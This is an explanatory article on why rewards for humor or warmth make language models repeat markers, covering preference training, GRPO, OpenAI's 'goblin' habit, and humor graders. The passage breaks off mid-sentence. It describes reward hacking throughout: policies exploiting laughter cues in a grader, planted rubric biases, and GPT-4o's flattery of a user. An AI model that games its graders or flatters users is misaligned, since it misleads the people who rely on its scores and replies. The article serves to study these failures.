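# Why rewards for humor, warmth and other vague traits produce repetitive behavior

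## How models are trained toward a style, and what it means for behavior to narrow

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that build chatbots on these models train them to be funny, warm or playful as well as correct. Models trained this way often reuse the same joke, phrase, emoji or sentence pattern far more often than they need to, given the range of good replies. Two questions need separate answers: why a model's behavior narrows at all, and why it narrows onto an outward sign of a quality such as humor rather than the quality itself.

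A model asked for a joke about coffee could give many good answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows a model giving the same one five times in a row, followed each time by the same two emoji: "Why did the coffee file a police report? Because it got mugged!" Beside it, the paper prints other jokes a model can produce, including one about a latte in therapy and one about cold brew being coffee on a gap year, and none is obviously worse. A blog post on the same work shows Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, the chatbots of three competing companies, all giving an identical coffee joke.

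This repetition goes back to ChatGPT's first months. In January 2023, Jentzsch and Kersting collected 1,008 of its jokes for *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023), and more than 90% were the same 25 jokes. One, about a scarecrow who was outstanding in his field, appeared 140 times. That joke and three others, about a blushing tomato, a sad math book and untrustworthy atoms, made up about half the collection.

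### From predicting text to pleasing a grader

Training starts with a base model, which has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). It has had no training in conversation, so it continues a text but doesn't reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, Lambert (2025) prompts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then adds text about the governor of Florida, about John McCain and about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a Llama 3.1 model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

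The first step of that further training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good replies and train the model to imitate the replies, token by token. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, its 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. SFT can teach a tone if the examples have that tone. But the examples don't show which of two replies is better.

Preference training adds comparisons between replies. Lambert gives the example of a user panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply tells the user to practice the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. Another first acknowledges that this sounds stressful, then suggests one quick run-through and some rest. Most people could immediately pick the warmer reply, though few could write down a rule for warmth. So developers collect many such choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them.

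The reward model takes a prompt x and a reply y and returns a single number, r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical treatment of pairwise contests, turns two of these numbers into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))]

The more one reply outscores the other, the more likely a person is to prefer it. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

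The reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between two replies' scores. Adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction, so no particular score means "funny". As Lambert points out, the winning reply in a pair is only better than the other reply, so it may still be a poor joke.

A grader is anything that turns a reply into a score, such as a reward model, a human rater, or a language model with written instructions. Anthropic has used the last of these to shape the character of its model Claude. In an interview that Lambert reproduces, Amanda Askell of Anthropic describes a procedure that uses no human ratings. She writes out a trait, and the model then writes user queries relevant to it, answers them, and ranks its own answers by how well they fit the description.

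### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

Once developers have a grader, they can use reinforcement learning to change the model itself. The model being trained, called the policy, defines a probability distribution over replies to each prompt. The training program picks a prompt, samples one or more replies (called rollouts) from the policy, gets a score for each, and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring replies more probable. It then repeats this with the adjusted policy.

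The score usually applies to the whole reply. If a reply scores well because of its punchline and also happens to end in an emoji, the update makes both more likely. Over many replies, the credit given to emoji should average out, unless emoji themselves raise the score.

A policy that pursues the score without limit can go badly wrong. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and floods of special characters. Most recipes therefore include a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy away from a reference model, which is usually the model as SFT left it. The policy then maximizes

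average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference model, and β the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over replies that the policy writes, of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. It is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability, and it becomes large when the policy favors replies that are rare under the reference model.

The penalty strongly discourages strange replies but is much weaker against settling on a reply that was already common. Suppose the reference model tells the mugging joke one time in ten. A policy that tells it every time has a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3. If the policy instead always told a joke that the reference model produces once in a million tries, the divergence would be about 13.8.

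Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for training on mathematics, changes how a score becomes an update. The policy writes a group of replies to the same prompt, and each reply's "advantage" is its distance from the group's average in standard deviations:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

A positive advantage raises a reply's probability and a negative one lowers it, so even a weak joke becomes more likely if it scores above its group's average. Suppose four coffee jokes score 2, 2, 2 and 3. The last has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. With scores of 2, 2, 2 and 2.01, the advantages would be practically the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference between scores. Lambert discusses how this gives more weight to groups with little variation, and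 a variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division to avoid it.

If every reply in the group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal. *RePO* (2025) lists this as a weakness of GRPO, especially once the policy's outputs have become less diverse. So if a policy already tells the same joke every time, comparing its replies will do little to move it toward other jokes. The KL penalty might help, but according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), a study of training on checkable tasks, many implementations of GRPO omit it by setting β to zero.

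### Why a joke has no answer key

In February 2025 Lambert asked two chatbots, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Both poems call the fish "bright and bold" in their opening lines. Lambert asks which poem is better and how anyone would tell. He contrasts this with the question of who is president of the United States, which has a right answer. When a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that must run, developers can reward correctness directly.

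Humor has no such check. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), an entry in a research competition on joke writing, treats a judgment that a joke is funny as a sample of some audience's preferences, which vary with culture and context, rather than as an objective truth. Warmth has no such check either. Polite phrases are easy to count, but the text of a reply doesn't show whether it comforted the reader.

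So the grader has to rely on features associated with the trait, the quality the trainer wants. Some are closely tied to it, such as a punchline that turns the setup around, which is a large part of what makes a joke work. Others only tend to accompany it, such as a pun on a familiar word or a grinning emoji. A marker is a surface feature that raises the score without being the trait. The Bradley-Terry fit doesn't separate markers from the trait, because the reward model gains accuracy from any feature that distinguishes the replies people chose from the ones they rejected. Graders of arithmetic have loopholes too, but a second, stricter test can expose those mistakes, whereas the second test for a joke is another person's opinion.

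### Lost variety, overused markers and reward hacking

People who write about repetitive models often treat three different problems as one. For example, repetition and reward hacking can occur separately, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines them when it describes the result of too little diversity as "repetitive, reward-hacked responses".

In mode collapse, or general loss of variety, a model's replies concentrate on one or a few of the many acceptable ones. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) defines it as producing outputs that are, on average, more alike than those of a target. By that measure, collapse is common but not inevitable, and some models are too varied instead. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) distinguish variety in next-token predictions from variety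 among finished replies, and find that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

Mode collapse can occur without any reward. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists ten answers to "Tell me a funny joke" from a model after ordinary SFT, in which no grader scored anything. Four are about a chicken at a séance and three are about atoms. Collapse also doesn't mean that any single reply is bad. Gwern's overview, *Generative AI mode collapse*, notes that post-training often improves the default reply, while the lost diversity shows only across a collection of outputs. This is probably why casual users can miss it.

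Overuse of one marker shows up in how often it appears across different prompts. A model could write a new joke every time and end each one with the same emoji. A test that compared the jokes' content would show variety, but a regular reader would still tire of the emoji. A flawed reward isn't the only possible cause, since SFT examples full of emoji could produce the same habit. Lambert lists "Certainly!" and "As an AI language model" among the stock phrases of early chat models and considers them signs of over-optimization, but he says it is an open question which training errors produce such failures.

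In reward hacking, a model's score rises without the intended quality, but its replies can remain varied. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely flattering, and when a user reported feeling like both a god and a prophet, it called this "incredibly powerful". Lambert attributes this kind of behavior to preference data that gives too much weight to supportiveness and too little to accuracy. Flattery adapts to what the user has just claimed, so the replies need not look alike. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* advises developers to monitor the randomness of the replies, the share of distinct word sequences and the spread of the rewards. These measures should reveal a collapse in variety, but they could all miss flattery that differs from reply to reply.

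The coffee joke is plainly a case of lost variety. It would also be a case of reward hacking if the joke were bad, but it is a passable pun.

### Terms from the study of animals

Computing borrowed the word "reinforcement" from psychology in the 1960s, when psychologists had already spent decades studying how rewarded behavior changes form. Psychologists count a consequence, such as food, as reinforcement only if it makes the response before it more frequent. If getting food pellets doesn't make a rat press a lever more often, the pellets have not reinforced pressing.

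In shaping, a trainer reinforces successive approximations to a target response and tightens the criterion step by step. B. F. Skinner described the method in 1938 and named it in 1951. Shaping is necessary because reinforcement works only on behavior that the animal already performs in some form, as Lumen Learning's *Reinforcement* explains. Reinforcement learning has the same limit, since a grader can score only the replies that the policy writes.

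Extinction means no longer reinforcing a response that was reinforced before. A pigeon that has been getting grain for pecking a key will keep pecking for a while after the grain stops, then peck less and less.

Response stereotypy means repeating one form of a response even though other forms would earn the same reinforcement. A simple example is a rat that always presses its lever with its left paw, although it could also use its right paw or its nose.

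Zoo and shelter workers use the similar term "stereotypies" for behavior such as the pacing of a caged carnivore or the rocking of a captive primate. *Zoo Animal Welfare Assessment* gives an older definition, repetitive and invariant behavior with no apparent immediate function, and a newer one based on causes: frustration, repeated attempts to adapt to the surroundings, or a dysfunction of the central nervous system. *Stress in Free-Roaming and Shelter-Housed Dogs* contrasts such behavior with goal-directed action and ties it to chronic stress. In response stereotypy, the rat keeps using its left paw because that gets it fed every time, so neither stress nor confinement is needed to explain the behavior.

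## The goblin case: one rewarded personality followed from training to release

In April 2026, users found this line in the instructions that OpenAI gives its model GPT-5.5 inside Codex, a coding tool: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures, unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI had published the instructions with the tool's code, and the line appeared twice, as Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reported. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, posted on April 29, 2026, the company added the line because its models had developed a habit of putting goblins and similar creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for a playful personality.

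Outsiders who study such habits can usually only count them in finished replies. OpenAI could also examine the training rollouts and their scores, so in this case it's possible to trace a marker from the grader to the released product.

### How the habit came to light

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI first measured how often ChatGPT used the words "goblin" and "gremlin". Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company was investigating its verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the two words a few times and asked to include them. Since the launch, use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't say how common the words were before, and it wasn't especially alarmed at the time. A single "little goblin" in an answer could be charming, and no evaluation score or training metric had shown a problem.

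The habit became easy to notice with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. In the Hacker News post *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 complained of seeing the word in almost every conversation. In one recent chat it appeared three times in four messages, including in a warning that "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". The sentences around the word differed each time, so the model was overusing one word more than losing variety in general.

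OpenAI then found that the words were especially common in conversations with users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. ChatGPT's personalities work through a system prompt, standing instructions the model gets before the user's message. The Nerdy prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and included an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The parts of the prompt that OpenAI has published don't mention goblins or any other creature.

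The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. That works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses.

Other personalities changed too. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives the figures from OpenAI's chart, which compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2:

| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions |
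|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | fell |

OpenAI argues that a broad internet trend would have spread the word more evenly. This argument isn't decisive by itself and is weaker than the evidence from training, because a playful prompt would bring out any playful slang the model had picked up, whatever the source.

### What the audit compared

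More than one grader may score each rollout during training. OpenAI used Codex to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that didn't. Suppose the task is to explain why a spreadsheet keeps changing dates, and three of sixteen rollouts blame a goblin. The comparison would show whether those three scored higher, on average, than the other thirteen.

The reward signal that OpenAI designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. It tended to score replies with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. That figure is the share of datasets, not the share of goblin replies that won or the amount by which a goblin raised the score. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the advantage, but even a small one can be enough to establish the habit when training repeats the comparison many times.

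It also doesn't give the number of datasets. The smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with 16 favoring the creatures. If each dataset had been equally likely to lean either way, 16 or more would favor the creatures about one time in 75. So the pattern is unlikely to be an accident, even if the audit was that small.

Comparing replies to the same task rules out one explanation for the higher scores, that questions about fantasy games both produce goblins and score well. But replies that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, which could account for their scores. A sharper test would replace "goblin" with a plain noun, leave the rest of the reply unchanged and score it again. OpenAI doesn't report doing this, so the audit can't show how much of the advantage came from the word itself. Training could have a similar effect either way, because the score applies to the whole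 reply.

### From one personality to the rest

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. To see whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions.

The same relative increase can produce very different frequencies. If mentions of goblins rose from 1 reply in 100 to 10 in 100 with the Nerdy prompt, the same relative increase without it might be from 1 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000. At that rate, most users would never see one. But ChatGPT handles so many conversations outside Nerdy that even a low rate there produces many mentions in total.

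The figures from released models don't fit this neatly. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions grew about 40-fold under Nerdy but only 1.6-fold under the default personality. These figures compare two finished models in conversation with the public, while the training figures follow one model through training, so the two needn't agree. Still, the drop under Efficient and Professional suggests that the habit spread mainly to settings with a similar tone. In *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), the linguistics blogger Ace Linguist likewise reports often meeting gremlins in casual chats but never in Codex, and suspects this is because they only ever address Codex "in an authoritative voice".

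OpenAI also describes a feedback loop through recycled training data:

1. A grader rewards playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded replies contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The word becomes more common in rollouts.
4. OpenAI uses rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model trained on those examples produces the word even more readily.

The fourth step matters because a model that imitates an example learns to use the word "goblin" along with the correct answer. If the example no longer comes with the Nerdy prompt, the model learns to use the word in ordinary conversation. More rollouts then contain the word at the start of the next round of reinforcement learning.

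A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, which explains the strange list in the Codex instruction. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI doesn't say how many of these examples came from earlier models' rollouts, or how much they added to the habit. The loop is plausible, but there is less evidence for its last two steps than for the first three. The parallel rise during training may not have needed recycled data, since reinforcement learning can directly change behavior in settings where the reward never applied. Researchers have since tested this kind of spread in the laboratory. One paper, *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), used the opening words of the Nerdy prompt.

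### Four repairs and a model already in training

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The earlier shares suggest that total mentions would fall by roughly two-thirds if former Nerdy users then saw them at the same rate as everyone else. But retiring Nerdy only removed a prompt, so GPT-5.4 still had whatever tendency it had learned.

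OpenAI also removed the reward signal that favored goblins and filtered examples containing creature words out of the training data. These changes could help only models trained afterward, and GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even with GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses left out. OpenAI's employees noticed as soon as they began testing it in Codex. When Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, asked the model to draw a unicorn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

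So OpenAI added the fourth repair, an instruction in Codex against mentioning creatures. The company also published a command that starts Codex without that instruction, for users who want the goblin references back.

PC Gamer's criticism that the instruction was a "band aid solution" that left the root cause alone is fair to the instruction itself, but OpenAI had also removed the reward and filtered the data. Riedl of Northeastern University expects more behaviors like this to slip through because companies are under pressure to release better models faster (Northeastern Global News, 2026).

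ChatGPT was still mentioning goblins after OpenAI's post. In early May, *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026), an article in the Apple newsletter TidBITS, listed eight sentences from one long conversation about a presentation. One described converting slides from PowerPoint to Keynote as "a tidy little file-format goblin wearing a necktie". The changes to training came too late for the models then in use, so these examples don't show that the changes failed. OpenAI's post also describes the instruction as a measure for Codex, so it wouldn't cover an ordinary ChatGPT conversation.

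### Whether later models still do it

The habit is easy to miss in a quick test. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, written just before OpenAI's explanation, describes about an hour of experiments on five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. When asked without a system prompt what they would want to discuss if the topic were fantasy and adventure, the models mentioned goblins in only 2 of 50 replies, neither from GPT-5.5. When asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times. The writer took this as evidence that training from human feedback had not caused the habit, but later added a link to OpenAI's post and conceded that someone who had suspected the raters was right.

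These prompts probably tested the wrong thing. The users who complained had asked about contracts or file formats, not creatures, and got goblins as metaphors, often well into a conversation. Arena, a site where people compare models, had many more ordinary conversations like these. It confirmed the rise in creature words across GPT models and noted that its site did not instruct models to avoid them.

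There doesn't seem to be a public count of goblin mentions for the GPT-6 series. Before the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joked that GPT-6 would come "with extra goblins", according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman just dropped a big hint that GPT-6 is coming soon*, but the joke isn't evidence about the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model released that September, lists many tests, including ones for jailbreaks, health advice, hallucinations and deception. Its chapters on safety and alignment list no test of verbal habits. It is reasonable to expect fewer goblins after the changes to training, but nobody outside OpenAI can yet say how well those changes worked.

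Users have noticed other habits since. In *GPT-5.6 dialogue behavior*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes fictional characters who keep answering each other by redefining a word from the previous line. One character says "They need the seventh", and another replies that they want it, since "Need belongs to another category." Telling the model to avoid this helped in some scenes, but the pattern came back in new variants. Newer models also swear more, mostly when they're stuck on a task, according to TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026). Nobody has traced either habit to a particular reward, so they may have different causes.

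### Why creatures, and how much the reward explains

OpenAI doesn't explain why the Nerdy reward favored creatures, which is the biggest gap in its account. It also doesn't say whether the scores came from people, a reward model or a language model with written instructions. Before the post appeared, the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a couple of human raters "must have been really into it" and that training had overemphasized their taste. Amanda Askell of Anthropic hoped that the raters simply loved goblins. If the grader was a language model, its own associations with nerdiness could have led it to favor creatures.

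Other guesses concern where the word came from. A commenter in the Hacker News thread pointed out that engineers already say "gremlins in the machine" for hidden trouble in a messy system, so the word is a short and useful explanation. Ace Linguist suspects it came from the social network Tumblr, whose users call themselves gremlins and goblins, and cites reports of a 2024 deal to supply Tumblr posts to OpenAI for training. Both ideas help explain why the policy wrote these words often enough for the grader to score them, but not why the grader scored them above other playful words.

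The habit is also older than GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist searched their own chat history and found "gremlin" in a GPT-4o conversation from November 23, 2024, and often in March and April 2025. The first "goblin" appeared on March 27, 2025, probably also from GPT-4o. One person's chats can't show how common the words were, but they show that ChatGPT used "gremlin" a year before OpenAI's first count. OpenAI acknowledges that the pattern may have started earlier. The Nerdy reward therefore seems to have strengthened an existing habit rather than started it. OpenAI doesn't say when training with that reward began, so an earlier reward, or the text that the models learned from, may have produced the first goblins.

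It's also unclear how much the Nerdy prompt increased goblin mentions independently of the reward. OpenAI says the prompt "partially explained the quirkiness". If its wording didn't change, the prompt can't explain why mentions rose during training. But it may account for much of the gap between Nerdy and the other personalities, and the 66.7% share reflects both the prompt and the reward. OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving the prompt to a version of the model from before the Nerdy reward and counting its goblin mentions.

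OpenAI takes the parallel rise in goblin mentions without the Nerdy prompt as a sign that the habit transferred from Nerdy training. That is probably right, but the evidence has a similar weakness, because another part of training that favored goblins everywhere would also raise mentions at about the same rate with and without the prompt.

OpenAI could settle this by training two copies of a model from the same starting point, only one of them with the Nerdy reward, and counting creature words in their outputs with and without the prompt. A third copy, trained with the reward but without recycled rollouts in its fine-tuning data, would show how much the feedback loop adds. OpenAI has published no such experiment. Comparing GPT-5.5 with its successors would be a poor substitute, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data at the same time, and the models differ in many other ways.

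## What a grader of humor or style responds to

OpenAI hasn't explained why its Nerdy reward favored goblins, but other experiments show how a grader can learn to reward a word or an emoji. A reward model gives higher scores to replies with such markers because the markers help it predict which replies people chose.

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of jokes, and only one joke in each pair ends with a laughing emoji. They prefer the joke with the emoji 60 times, perhaps because people who write good jokes also like emoji. A reward model based only on the emoji would give it a score of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. That score is accurate for the jokes the raters saw, but a policy can put the emoji after any joke, and the reward model will still add 0.41.

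### Signs of approval in preference data

Real preference data contain many such signs. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, searched RewardBench2, a collection of human preferences, for surface features that separate preferred replies from rejected ones. In the safety section, apologetic refusals separated them best, with an odds ratio of 161. An odds ratio of 1 would mean the apology gave no information about which replies people preferred.

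The same feature needn't help everywhere. In another part of the collection, length and heavy formatting were associated with rejection. In the part that tests whether replies meet precise requirements, none of 95 candidate features distinguished the rejected replies from the others. Surface signs may matter less when a requirement can be checked, although *UNMASK* cautions that its search may have been unable to express the relevant features.

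Many reward models respond to these signs in the data. *SteerRM* (2026) cites RM-Bench, a benchmark whose hardest comparisons control for style so that it doesn't indicate which reply is better. On those comparisons, many reward models do little better than guessing.

A reward model that can recognize the right answer may still give credit for something else. *One Bias After Another* (2026) took questions where each of five reward models had already scored the correct answer highest, then tested the models again with a suggestion from the user added. All five favored agreement with the user to a statistically significant degree, though the four newer models did much better than the oldest.

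### A reward for positive sentiment

The best-known early example is an anecdote in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous researcher Janus, who heard it from Paul Christiano. While Christiano worked at OpenAI, the company accidentally trained a GPT model too far against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever prompt the model got, its continuation ended up describing a wedding party. The story usually led to the wedding in a reasonable way, but at least once the model ended the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

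This is a secondhand account, which Janus introduces with "It was something like this". The prompts all came from a fiction dataset, and as far as Christiano knew, OpenAI didn't investigate further. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), a team at OpenAI that included Christiano, trained a model to continue text with positive sentiment. The post doesn't connect that work with the anecdote, though both may describe the same model.

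A comment under the post suggests that the reward model was poor at classifying sentiment and was probably more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding was the highest-scoring ending for any story. Unlike an emoji after a dull joke, a wedding party does have the rewarded trait, but it replaced every other happy ending. The reward model scored each continuation separately, so the hundredth wedding could score as well as the first.

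*Mysteries of mode collapse* also discusses a case that OpenAI documented. A model over-optimized to summarize posts wrote nearly every summary from one template, which included the misspellings "postponees" and "thoghtwise". Raters probably didn't want those misspellings, but they had somehow become part of a high-scoring summary.

### Predicting laughter from laughter

*Comedic Fool's Gold* (Larson, 2026) describes a humor grader and its faults in much more detail. Larson wanted a model that would be good-humored in ordinary conversation, so didn't ask it for jokes in training. Instead, the model being trained (the policy) talks with a partner model while they do an office task, such as sorting a supply closet or debugging a spreadsheet. On scheduled turns, the partner is told to tease the policy, make a joke, complain, swear in frustration or point out something odd. The policy is told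 only to reply naturally in one or two sentences.

A third model acts as the audience. It continues the conversation as the other participant, and the grader looks at the probability that its next message begins with laughter. Larson calls the resulting humor score "taste":

T = average over turns of max(L + 18.4, 0) / 18.4

L is the natural logarithm of the probability of laughter. T is 1 if laughter is certain and 0 if its probability is about one in 100 million or less.

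The audience has this weakness because it is a program that continues text, and in written conversation, laughter often follows laughter. Larson added "Haha!" to the policy's latest message in 500 saved conversations, which raised L by an average of 6.36 nats. A nat is one unit on the natural-log scale, so this increase multiplies the probability by e^6.36, or about 580. Adding a laughing emoji raised L by 5.75 nats, which multiplies the probability by about 310.

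Other short additions raised L much less than explicit laughter did. The cheerful "Nice!" added 1.19 nats, "Hmm." added 0.16, and "Okay." lowered L by 0.04.

By the formula for T, one "Haha!" in ten turns would add about 0.035 to taste, more than twice Larson's target of 0.015 for an entire training run. A policy could have met that target by laughing at its own remarks, if the grader had read them unchanged. Larson points out that laughter might also amuse real people, which these tests didn't measure.

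The first repair removed laughter from the policy's messages before the audience model read them, without changing the policy's actual replies. It left the partner's occasional laughter in the transcript. In a controlled comparison, the partner's laughter raised the policy's taste score by 0.102 on each turn that followed it. Removing that laughter made practically no difference on turns where the partner hadn't laughed earlier.

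Because of this second fault, training mostly rewarded luck. Larson used GRPO, so if the partner happened to laugh in one conversation of a group, the policy got credit for it. Across 1,600 groups, the partner's laughter was the best predictor of which conversation scored higher on taste. All 19 features Larson measured explained about 10% of the variation within groups, while the policy's own features explained 1.2%.

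Larson then removed laughter from both speakers' messages. Eight additions that had been worth 5.3 to 7.5 nats, including "lol", "heh" and "lmfao", now had almost no effect. But the filter relied on an incomplete list. Three emoji and the emoticon "xD" still added 4.4 to 5.6 nats, and "(laughs)" added about 2.

### Nonsense that passed as surprise

A joke often breaks an expectation in a way that makes sense afterward. Larson tried to measure this directly, using a sentence encoder, a model that represents each sentence as a point so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The procedure had three steps:

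1. A language model predicts an ordinary continuation of the conversation.
2. It predicts again, this time expecting a twist.
3. The policy's reply passes if it is far from the ordinary prediction but closer to the one with the twist.

Larson tested the measure on witty replies and on real replies with their words in random order. Only 12 of 50 witty replies passed, so the measure missed about three-quarters of them, while 13 of 50 scrambled replies passed. Given one reply of each kind, the measure ranked the witty one higher 51% of the time, which is about what chance would give.

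A fluency filter can catch shuffled sentences because a chat model can calculate how probable a sequence of words is, and shuffled sentences are very improbable. On this set of replies, the fluency score separated real sentences from shuffled ones perfectly. But when Larson combined a fluency filter with a later version of the surprise test, the combination also rejected some witty replies. That may be hard to avoid, since a good joke is usually less predictable than an ordinary answer. The combination also failed broader checks, so Larson didn't use it in training. The evidence that it rejected witty replies comes from the project's log, and Larson didn't recalculate it for the paper.

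Larson also trained a scorer, Jestimator, on human ratings from the *New Yorker*'s cartoon caption contest. It learned to rank new captions, but when it scored replies in conversation, it tended to rank them in the opposite order from the audience model. Larson reviewed pairs of replies and, when one seemed better, usually agreed with the audience model, though sometimes neither reply was funny. One person's taste can't settle which scorer is better, but the disagreement between the scorers shows that learning to rank captions isn't enough to establish a general sense of humor.

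A smaller model trained to imitate the audience model's scores also failed, and it too was sensitive to laughter cues.

Other researchers have had similar trouble fixing exploits. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to imitate human conversation, with the small language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the grader. The models wrote extremely long replies, kept reaffirming what the other person had said and sometimes repeated recent turns word for word. Better filters and a length-based reward stopped some of this but led to other exploits. All the exploits worked less well against a much stronger grader, Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers didn't train against it because of its cost and usage limits, so its weaknesses remain unknown.

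*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) explains why blocking one marker can move training toward another. A reward model relies on several surface features that occur together. If a developer penalizes length, the policy may still earn reward by agreeing with the user or sounding confident. The penalty can also remove useful information, because each feature carries some real information about quality. The paper cites two methods that reduced the influence of length but more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer reply.

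### Three training runs

Larson trained the policy three times, for 200 steps each, starting each later run from the model that the previous one had produced. The reward combined taste with credit for staying on topic and not repeating itself, plus penalties for certain formatting. To evaluate the result, Larson used a different combination:

C = F × (1 − S) × (1 + 0.5T) × B

F is the share of turns that stay on topic, S is the worst self-repetition, and T is the taste score. B is 0 if any turn contains Chinese characters or text between asterisks, and 1 otherwise, so one such turn can reduce the whole conversation's score to zero. A perfect taste score can raise it by only half.

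| Run | Share of reward for taste | Gain in C (target) | Gain in taste (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-C | 0.3 | +0.0593 (0.03) | little change |
| RL-D | 0.6 | +0.0257 (0.03) | +0.0032 (0.015) |
| RL-E | 0.6 | +0.0903 (0.02) | +0.0092 (0.015) |

All gains are relative to the original model. Only RL-E used the repaired grader that ignored both speakers' laughter. When Larson rescored RL-D's conversations with that grader, the small gain in taste fell from 0.0032 to 0.0001.

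RL-E easily met its target for the combined score, but most of the improvement had little to do with humor. Out of 1,000 conversations, the number that scored zero fell from 184 to 110. The original model's other conversations averaged about 0.8, so the drop in zeros accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gain. By the formula, the improvement in taste would add only about 0.005 to the combined score. Two repetitions with new conversations produced taste gains of 0.0148 and 0.0086, again below the taste target. Nobody asked people to rate the conversations, so it's unclear whether the model became funnier.

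The policy also didn't learn the laughter exploit. During RL-E, most explicit laughter no longer improved the score, and its rate rose only from 5.39% to 5.99%. "xD" and the three emoji are a better test because the filter's list omitted them and they were still worth several nats. Across about 150,000 turns, one of those emoji appeared at most 15 times per 16,000 turns, and the other three expressions at most twice.

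The model probably didn't learn to exploit the grader's preference for these emoji because it rarely used them. If a group contains eight conversations of ten turns each, the most common emoji would appear in about one group in 13, and the others in one in 100 or fewer. If no conversation in a group contains an emoji, the group's scores can't favor it. Even when one does, the training reward averages the emoji's benefit over the whole conversation, so other differences between the conversations may outweigh it. The model might have learned the exploit in a longer run.

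An exploitable grader doesn't always lead to an exploit, because the policy must first write the marker often enough for training to reward it. ChatGPT may already have been writing "gremlin" that often before the Nerdy reward.

### Planting a bias on purpose

In most training runs, nobody knows all the grader's biases or when the policy begins to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding biases themselves. Their setup, CHERRL, uses a language model that scores replies against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A second judge looks for one planted feature:

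biased score = rubric score + α × b

The bonus b is 1 if the reply contains the feature and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments, α was 0.5. Training used the biased score, but the researchers also tracked the rubric score separately so they could see when the two diverged.

They tested four biases on two sets of tasks. VerInstruct tests instruction following, and HealthBench contains health questions. The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small model. It exploited the bias in six of the eight runs:

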